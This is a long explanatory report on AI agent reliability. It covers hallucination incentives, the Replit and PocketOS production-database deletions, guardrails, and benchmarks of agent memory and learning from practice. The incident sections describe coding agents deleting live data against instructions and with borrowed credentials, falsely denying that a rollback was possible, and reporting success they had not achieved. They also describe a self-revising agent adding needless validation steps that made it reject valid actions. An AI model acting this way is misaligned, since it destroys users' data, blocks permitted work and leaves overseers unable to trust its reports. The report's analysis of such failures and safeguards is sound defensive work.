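At t = 0.75, an answer given with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the aim as "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model abstains whenever its confidence is below the target for that setting.

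The same arithmetic applies to actions. If a wrong deletion does 9,999 times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent should delete only when it is more than 99.99% sure. Checking that an agent's confidence is accurate at that level would take a very large number of trials, which is a good reason to make deletions reversible so that mistakes do less harm.

### Objections to the guessing account

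OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the proof about pretraining does not make false statements inevitable in finished products, because a model can abstain. The claim about later training is less certain than the proof. Right-or-wrong marking certainly never punishes a guess, but how much it shapes commercial models is an empirical question.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that marking is only part of the cause. The blog Live in the Future reported results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three companies compete on much the same public benchmarks, so their own training choices must explain much of the gap.

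These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. The rates are also easy to misread. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, and declined about 6%. With a 3-point penalty per error, its average score would fall from 0.57 to about −0.54. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model warned of the penalty might decline more often.

The remedy also needs a model whose confidence is higher on the questions it gets right. A model that is 70% confident about everything would decline every question at t = 0.75, including those it would have answered correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better than older ones at identifying the GAIA tasks they had failed. Permission to stop has drawbacks even for better models. In the DMAIC-Bench experiment described earlier, it made the top-ranked agent much better at halting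 invalid analyses but worse at continuing valid ones.

In the Replit incident, the guessing account explains the agent's false statement about rollback better than the deletion itself, where the agent acted against a plain instruction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They acknowledged that retrieval, self-checking and human feedback help, but noted that hallucinations persist in state-of-the-art models. Researchers could test the theory directly by training two copies of a model under the two marking schemes and comparing how often each one bluffs.

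### Invented tools, misread results and false success

An agent can guess at any point in its loop. Mitchell and colleagues list invented tools, real tools called with wrong arguments, and misrepresented tool results. Invented tools do the least harm, because the harness cannot run them and returns an error. The software may accept a wrong argument, as when an agent supplies the identifier of a live database instead of a test copy. A misread result can cause errors in later steps. If a query returns nothing because the connection is broken, and the agent concludes that the table is empty, every step it bases on that conclusion may be sensible and still be wrong.

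A false report of success can mislead the person who has to decide whether to check the work. Lemkin was not a professional developer reading each line of code, and he relied mainly on the agent's reports to know what it had done. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Yin and colleagues, who found that efforts to improve models' reasoning increased tool hallucination. This is one result, but it is a reason not to assume that more capable models will fix the problem by themselves.

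Reliable estimates of how often agents falsely report success are hard to find. Most of the failed runs in the Thinkingbox benchmark would have looked like completed work to users, but it rarely checked what the agents told them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion took place on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match, searched for another, and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete a storage volume that held the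 live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

The backups Crane could see were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April.

Crane published the agent's "confession", in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This matches the theory of Kalai and colleagues, but it deserves no more weight than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. The confession opens with a quoted rule against guessing, apparently one of the agent's instructions, so the idea of guessing was already in its context.

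Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in a post titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed that the command took effect at once and could not be undone, although the same deletion made through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one environment, but admitted that the design made it easy to create one with too much access. If he is right, a token limited to staging should have prevented the loss.

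The missing grace period also put data at risk from human mistakes. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one, as they reported in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum. A Railway employee confirmed in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. So Railway knew of the hazard before the PocketOS agent deleted the database.

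### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

Lemkin's freeze and Cursor's rule against destructive commands were both text in the model's context. Such text makes a forbidden action less likely but does not block it. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and both incidents support his conclusion.

| Safeguard | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
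| Separate test and live systems | None; one database served both | Present, but the token worked in both |
| Limited permissions | Agent could alter live data | Token for managing domains could delete volumes |
| Confirmation outside the model | None | None for commands sent by software |
| Backups or undo | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it | Visible backups vanished; Railway recovered the data |

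*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) distinguishes controls that make a failure less likely from those that limit the damage. Separation and narrow permissions can do both. An agent without write access to live data cannot delete it, whatever its model generates. Backups only limit the damage, and they help only if they survive whatever destroyed the original and someone knows they exist. The false statement about rollback was therefore itself dangerous.

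Confirmation works only if the agent cannot supply it. Requiring the user to type a volume's name protects little because an agent can type it too, so Crane asked for approval to go through a separate channel, such as a text message or email. That still depends on the person reading the request, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them closely.

Both companies changed their systems. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours even when software sends the command, and it also delays deleting the backups. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy. Replit took time to extend this separation to every customer, and some older applications copied from one another shared a database until June 2026.

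The agent's changes can still reach live data. When a user publishes a new version, Replit updates the production database with the structural changes the agent made in development. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user can lose a column's contents by failing to confirm that the column was only renamed.

Hosting companies also cannot make every mistake reversible. A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and an agent cannot take back a customer's records once it has emailed them to the wrong person.

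### Why incidents give no failure rate

More such reports followed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case involving junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another, so a deletion can spread to files elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker.

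Cyera's list can't show how often risky runs end badly because it doesn't count the ones that ended well. Its 188 cases would mean a rate of about 1 in 5,300 if they came from a million risky runs, but about 1 in 5 million if they came from a billion. The list is surely incomplete too. Lemkin and Crane posted about their cases and reporters picked up the stories, but a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of damage, so it benefits from a long list.

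Benchmarks do count successful runs, but they are usually far too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs with no such failure. Averages can also hide severity. In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, an agent gets 0.99 whether it commits one grave violation in 100 tasks or four minor ones. They therefore left safety out of their overall reliability score and treated it as a separate, hard constraint.

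## Learning across a sequence of tasks: tests of memory and experience

After Replit's agent deleted his database, Lemkin reported that it had broken another freeze within seconds. A person would probably be more careful after such a mistake, but an agent retains the lesson only if the system stores it in the model's weights or in persistent memory.

### Weights and memory as stores of learning

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe both options with one formula. They write θ for the weights and s for everything the harness retains, such as notes, records and saved procedures. An experience e takes the system from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′):

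(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

U is the update procedure. For the airline agent that misread the basic economy rule, training the model on the supervisor's correction would change θ, while saving a note would change only s, so that θ′ = θ. Continual learning means improving over a sequence of tasks in either way while keeping earlier abilities.

A lesson stored in a model's weights is available in every later task without any lookup, and the model may apply it to cases that look quite different from the original. But the same weights serve many tasks, so training that helps with one can hurt another. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this danger, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

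Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give a formula for the damage from one small training step. If the weights were at their best for the old tasks, the error on those tasks rises by about

½ η² gᵀHg

Here g is the direction in which training on the new task moves the weights, η is the size of the step, and H describes how steeply the old error rises in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights, and H is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 to the old error, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0005. How much the model forgets therefore depends on which weights move as well as how far.

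*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the practical reasons why operators seldom retrain a model while it is in use. Retraining can cause forgetting and takes a lot of computation, and there is no reliable way to undo a mistake once it has spread across the weights. Providers also usually serve the same weights to many customers, so a lesson from one airline would affect all the others. A note is much easier to handle because someone can read, correct or delete it.

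Most of what agent products call learning is text saved in persistent memory. Saving text doesn't overwrite the model's weights, but the system can still forget in practice. As the store grows, a search may rank an old note too low for the harness to retrieve it, and may return outdated or contradictory notes instead.

### Forty questions about one unfamiliar database

A rising score does not prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score may also reflect ability the model already had. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by comparing each system's score when it kept its experience from problem to problem with its score when it started every problem afresh. The gain is the difference between the two scores.

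Their benchmark, published in June, covers six domains: fixing bugs in two code repositories, monitoring radio channels, estimating survival from a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Each domain has a hidden structure that a model cannot know from training but can discover while working through the problems. Two or three experts checked each domain for realism and for whether early discoveries would help later. Nearly every system went through each sequence five times, with the problems shuffled where the design allowed it.

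In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without being told how the tables are organised. The designers disguised the column names, changing "price" to "prc" and "verified purchase" to "vrf". They also planted inconsistencies like those in real company databases. Prices for electronics are in cents, while those for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. One column holds an outdated average rating and is mostly empty.

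The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. For example, one question is how many verified purchases there were in electronics. An agent that already has a record of the right table and column needs only one query and scores 0.93. An agent that first uses three queries to find them again scores 0.73.

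After question 20, the database changes. The electronics data gains a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. An agent that relies on its notes from the first half can still run its old price query without an error message, but it will get a wrong answer.

To compare domains with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divided the gain by the room for improvement:

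normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%, because it had only 0.20 left to gain.

### Keeping the whole history beat most memory systems

The best results came from the simplest approach, which keeps the whole history in the context unless the history becomes too long to fit. The alternatives included a notepad that the model updates, a memory system called Mem0 that extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons.

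| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Fair comparisons are between systems that use the same model. ACE ran on GPT-5.4, so its benchmark is the 20.1% gain from keeping the whole history on that model, not Sonnet's 25.4%. ACE gained less than half as much at more than three times the cost. Mem0, however, matched the whole history on GPT-5.4 in both gain and cost, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping everything is slightly overstated.

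The averages also conceal large differences between domains. Applying the formula to the raw scores for Sonnet 4.6 gives these normalised gains:

| Domain | Whole history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 71% | 75% |
| Database | 25% | 11% |
| Radio channels | 24% | 23% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 8% |
| Disease survival | 7% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% |

At poker, Sonnet won about 2.6 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) per hand when it started each hand afresh, but only about 1.0 when it kept notes in the notepad. In the survival task, the notepad version had the largest gain of all 12 systems but also the lowest score. Its results without experience were so bad that it could improve a lot and still come last, so the gain is hard to interpret without the score.

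Asawa and colleagues saw systems hold on to wrong conclusions from early problems even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also saw the opposite error, in which a system changed its conclusions in response to feedback that didn't justify the change. In one sales run, the agent received overall scores with no breakdown by product. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York and cut the forecast to a constant 230 or so a year. After the next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year, up to 580 beds in 2040.

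The published margins of error are probably too narrow because they leave out chance variation in the baseline. The team repeated the runs with experience but did the runs without it only once. The sequences are also fairly short, at 12 to 120 problems. An agent that works for a year will produce far more history than fits in a context window, so the approach that did best here will not work indefinitely.

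### Five-level ladders of professional work

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", each a series of five assignments, or levels, in one job. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next.

In one ladder, a company's chips contain an old version of a freely available processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the chips. It then measures how a faulty counter behaves, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares the patched version for a security review, and writes a notice of known faults for customers. Each later assignment draws on earlier findings. The harness can also carry notes from one ladder to the next, while the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

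Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two trials. In the first, an agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. It completed 23.3% of the ladders in full in the second trial. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement between trials was 5.3 percentage points.

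These numbers measure how much difficult work agents can finish, but they are a poor measure of how much agents learn, because a capable model that remembers nothing could outscore a weaker one that learns a lot. No run erased the harness's memory before each ladder, although Zhao and colleagues name this as the comparison that would isolate the value of retained knowledge.

Agents got feedback and another attempt together, so either or both could explain the improvement in the second trial. An agent that passes a level half the time would pass it 75% of the time with two independent attempts, even if it ignored the feedback. The actual improvement was much smaller than this 25-point gain, so most failures were probably not bad luck.

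Low scores on the upper levels are equally hard to interpret. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. If an agent met each item with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it would pass 68% of 19-item levels but only 47% of 37-item levels, with no change in what it had learned. An agent that fails the first level also automatically fails the other four. In 32 of the 120 ladders, neither the assignments nor the checklists refer to any file from an earlier level, so the later levels in those ladders may depend less on earlier work.

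Grading adds some uncertainty. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items in a sample of 60 submissions, which leaves about 23 disagreements. A single disagreement can change the result for a whole level, unless the submission had already failed on another item.

A comparison of two harnesses gives the strongest hint that the handling of experience matters. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the harnesses differ in many other ways, so memory may account for only part of the gap. Newer models did not always do better. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, compared with 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

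Both benchmarks spread experience over different problems. EBR-bench and EdgeBench, which the next section covers, let an agent practise a single task at length.

### When experience makes an agent worse

In many memory systems, a model rewrites its stored lessons after each task to account for the latest result, rather than keeping records of what happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated rewriting can ruin these lessons.

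They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The team then had it build a memory from those same puzzles, with the correct solutions supplied, and update it after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one, so the solutions themselves were not the problem. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the results show that this is roughly the share it still solved.)

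The drop from 100% overstates the usual damage, because the team had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, run ten times, pass@1 was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The first difference could be chance, but the 20-point loss after ten rounds is well beyond the variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the updating caused the harm by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varying only what it was allowed to do to its memory.

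| Rule for updating the memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons hurt performance, and so did letting the model see its old lessons while it wrote new ones, probably because it built on their mistakes. Even the best form of written lessons did worse than the raw records. A lesson leaves out details, often including the conditions under which it applies. In a simulated web shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product, and removing it raised the success rate.

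The text in memory became less accurate with each revision, even though the model's weights never changed and it was given no new type of task. This makes the problem different from catastrophic forgetting.

Stronger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their own memory in a coding harness and followed them for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above where it started. Measuring from the peak somewhat exaggerates a decline, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, but GPT-5.5 also finished ten points below its starting score.

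Accurate experience can also do harm when it is irrelevant. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight memory systems that all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent repeated one task at intervals while working through about 100 others. In some sequences, most of the other tasks had solutions that had helped with the repeated task in earlier tests. In the rest, most had solutions that had made it harder.

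On programming problems, four of the eight systems scored below the same model without memory, whichever kind of sequence they faced, and three did so on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. By the twelfth appearance of the repeated task, five systems scored lower than they had after a short warm-up, even when most of their experience was helpful, and all eight did when most of it was unhelpful.

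The case for raw records is less clear when the systems are compared individually. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, was the best of the eight systems at programming, but at tool use it did slightly worse than an agent without memory. A system that stores short causal rules did best on the tool tasks, though it was less than a point ahead of plain retrieval of past records. The best form of memory seems to depend on the kind of work, so an operator may have to test several.

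Agents can also change their own procedures, with similar effects. Yu and colleagues started with an agent that handled simple customer-service tasks from *τ²-Bench* and let a model revise its workflow to cope with harder ones. The model kept adding validation steps. Each was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they made the agent reject valid actions. The agent then completed 41.8% of the simple tasks. In a second version, the team reminded the model of the original workflow's goals and constraints during each revision, and the agent completed 52.8%. This version also did better on the hard tasks, completing 33.4% against 23.9%, so protecting old abilities did not hinder new ones. The main results compare the two versions only after revision, so the 11-point gap does not measure how much the first version forgot.

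Personal data in memory and stereotypes that agents form from experience raise separate problems, which later sections take up.

### Can better memory or weight updates close the gap?

Most of these failures come from particular designs, which can be improved. Yang and colleagues added a filter that judges each retrieved item before the agent sees it, then passes it on in full, reduces it to a general hint or drops it. They tested the filter on three systems with both types of task and both types of sequence, and forgetting fell in all 12 cases. However, AutoSkill's average score on programming fell by two to three points, presumably because the filter also removed some useful experience.

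*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for memory. Its system, KEEL, avoids the free rewriting that did much damage in Zhang and colleagues' tests. After each task, a model compares the result of each automatic check with the record of what the agent did. It can use passed checks to support a reusable skill and failed checks to produce a lesson about what to avoid.

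KEEL tracks the individual claims within each skill. A new claim starts as a draft or as provisional, and becomes confirmed when a later task supports it. If a later task contradicts it, KEEL hides the claim from the agent but keeps it on file. A corrected version has to be added as a new claim and needs its own support.

Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a set of 166 tasks in 20 families of related work.

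| Model | Without stored knowledge | With KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% |

For Opus 4.6, this was also well above the 53.6% it reached with SkillFlow's own method of storing skills. The timing suggests the agents were learning. On the first task in each family, when the agents had nothing to remember, KEEL passed no more tasks than SkillFlow's method. From the second task to the eighth, KEEL beat agents without stored knowledge by an average of 11.9 points across the three models the team tested with every method.

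Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, got worse with KEEL, perhaps because it misinterpreted the evidence when writing its lessons or couldn't apply them afterwards. GPT-5.4 improved by seven tasks, which could be chance because each task was attempted only once. KEEL raised the cost for Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80 per task.

A more serious limitation is that KEEL needs a program that checks each item of the agent's work. Software projects often have automatic tests for this. Customer-service departments usually have none, and as the Thinkingbox results showed, most failed runs there look like completed work. If an agent cannot tell its failures from its successes, it may store the wrong lessons from both.

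Supporters of weight updates can argue that text will never be enough. Raw records grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to turn them into something more general. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests storing new experience in external memory and moving only stable, well-tested skills into the weights. Early mistakes would then stay in external memory, where someone can still delete them.

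The experimental support for this is still thin. Yu and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.6 billion and about 3 billion weights, on medical exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. To limit forgetting, they added a penalty to the training objective:

½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was for the earlier subjects, so training can change unimportant weights freely, while changes to important ones incur a large penalty. After all three subjects, the models with the penalty scored between 0.1 and 1.4 points higher than those without it. In anatomy, the smaller model scored 30.5% with the penalty and 29.4% without it on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%.

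We can infer little about what frontier models could do from such small results on such weak models. Continual Learning Bench would be a good way to test this because it is open to any system, but its June results included no method that updates weights.

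## Practising one task: a board game and twelve-hour projects

In July 2026 two research groups published studies of whether agents improve with practice, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports no improvement over 30 plays of one game. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, reports that agents improve along a smooth, predictable curve over 12 hours of work, and that newer models learn much faster than older ones. Both groups tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the choice of models cannot explain the disagreement. The disagreement comes mostly from what each group counted as improvement.

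### Thirty plays of Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI built its benchmark, EBR-bench, on this game because it needs very little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it from training. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, takes a person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

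The agent received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same five days 10 or 30 times. Epoch told it that only the last fifth of the plays would count and encouraged it to take notes. With 30 plays, it could use the first 24 purely to experiment.

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no upward trend, and all three stayed far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. When Epoch recruited human testers later that month, it offered them a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI". GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

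The agents' main tactical weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card per round to the normal draw and 2.1 to fatigue, which would last about 7.7 rounds (24 / 3.1). The agents therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert to score in. They often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were draining their decks.

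The agents also experimented very little. The choice of deck matters more than any other decision, because the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Counting only the main options, there are 32 types of deck (4 backgrounds × 4 specialties × 2 roles), yet agents used a single type for between half and all of their practice plays. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice plays 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted. Better note-taking alone would not have fixed the problem, because an agent can't take notes on a better deck it has never tried.

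Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest for something close to an answer key. A later, more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. The models could evidently use good advice when it was concrete enough, but they weren't producing such advice from their own games.

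The July study was a weak basis for general claims about learning. It covered one game, and the human benchmark was one player's recollection of a recent, nearly perfect play. Epoch ran each model only one to three times, so random variation could have hidden a small gain. The harness was also simple, although brief trials with Codex, Claude Code and code execution did not significantly improve results.

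### Newer models do improve at the game

Epoch has since fixed several of these problems, and the results have changed. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a control condition added on 27 July. In the control, a model plays only twice and knows that both plays count. In the main condition, it has eight practice plays before its two scored ones. Epoch takes the better scored play from each condition and finds the difference, much as Continual Learning Bench calculates gain.

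At the end of July, a better test still found that the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which supported the original finding that agents don't get better at this game with practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays, so the original finding no longer holds for the best models.

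The comparison with humans is inexact. Epoch recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. The best of the remaining 13 completed all 21 objectives. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch measured their learning as the difference between their first two plays and their last two. Participants knew the first plays didn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores, although Epoch saw no one treat an early game as a throwaway.

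High scores can also have little to do with general skill at the game. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a report summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card bypasses much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. It was a legitimate discovery, since the best human player used it too. Epoch banned the card because the benchmark would otherwise mostly measure whether a model finds it.

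Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reported that frontier models had gone within months from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This improvement is from one model to the next, and it can happen without any model learning from its own games.

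The harness still affects how much learning EBR-bench can detect. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. Regular reorganising could also make the notes worse, as repeated rewriting did to stored lessons in the puzzle experiments in the previous section.

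Scores also depend on when the harness shortens the agent's history. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when it did so earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that agents could learn.

### Twelve hours on one project

EdgeBench gives an agent one large task and at least 12 hours to work on it. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation and 19 in professional work such as finance and law. The rest are 13 formal proofs and 8 games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

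The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge program, which checks the work against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The ByteDance team ran five models three times on each task and collected about 38,000 hours of agent work in all. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
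|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

The models ranked in the same order after two hours and after twelve. Every model scored more in its first two hours than it added in the next ten.

The team found that these averages closely follow a curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

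S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by time t. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply it rises. For example, if Smax is 60, tmid is 2 hours and β is 1, the scores are:

| Hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 51 | 55 |

With β = 2 instead, the score would be only 12 after one hour but 58 after twelve.

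The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores over time. When the team fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. It also fitted a smaller set of runs that lasted 72 hours. The smooth shape appears only in averages over many tasks, because on a single task an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

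The proposed explanation treats each task as a network of small achievements, in which each one makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the available score that the agent has already secured, progress depends on both x and what remains:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little is left to gain. Solving the equation gives the curve above. Using log t instead of t assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. This is plausible for some tasks, but the fit does not test it directly.

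The data support an S-shaped curve much more strongly than they support this particular formula. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the team's curve, so the choice between them depends mostly on theory. The South China Morning Post's headline, *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026), is hard to reconcile with a curve on which extra time adds less and less; in the worked example, the second twelve hours add four points.

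### How far luck could produce the same curve

EdgeBench plots the best score so far, which can never fall and tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. If a player's score in each game is a random number between 0 and 10, the average stays at 5 however often they play, but the best score in ten games will be about 9.1. EBR-bench would show no learning in this case, while a chart of best scores would show steady improvement.

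Luck can even produce EdgeBench's formula exactly. Suppose that an agent has a fixed chance per hour, λ, of stumbling on the solution to a task. The probability that it has found the solution by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Tasks differ in difficulty, so suppose that λ varies between them according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/tmid, which means many hard tasks and a few easy ones. The average over all tasks is then

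1 − 1/(1 + t/tmid) = 1/(1 + tmid/t)

This is the team's curve with β = 1, and it comes from an agent with no memory. The agents in the study were clearly doing more than guessing, but even a close fit to the curve does not prove that.

The ByteDance team ran a separate test to address the problem with best scores. They compared Opus 4.8 working continuously for twelve hours on each of 17 tasks with Opus 4.8 making six fresh two-hour attempts at each, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Both methods benefit from luck, so the 6.9-point difference is good evidence that keeping earlier work helps, at least for this model on these tasks.

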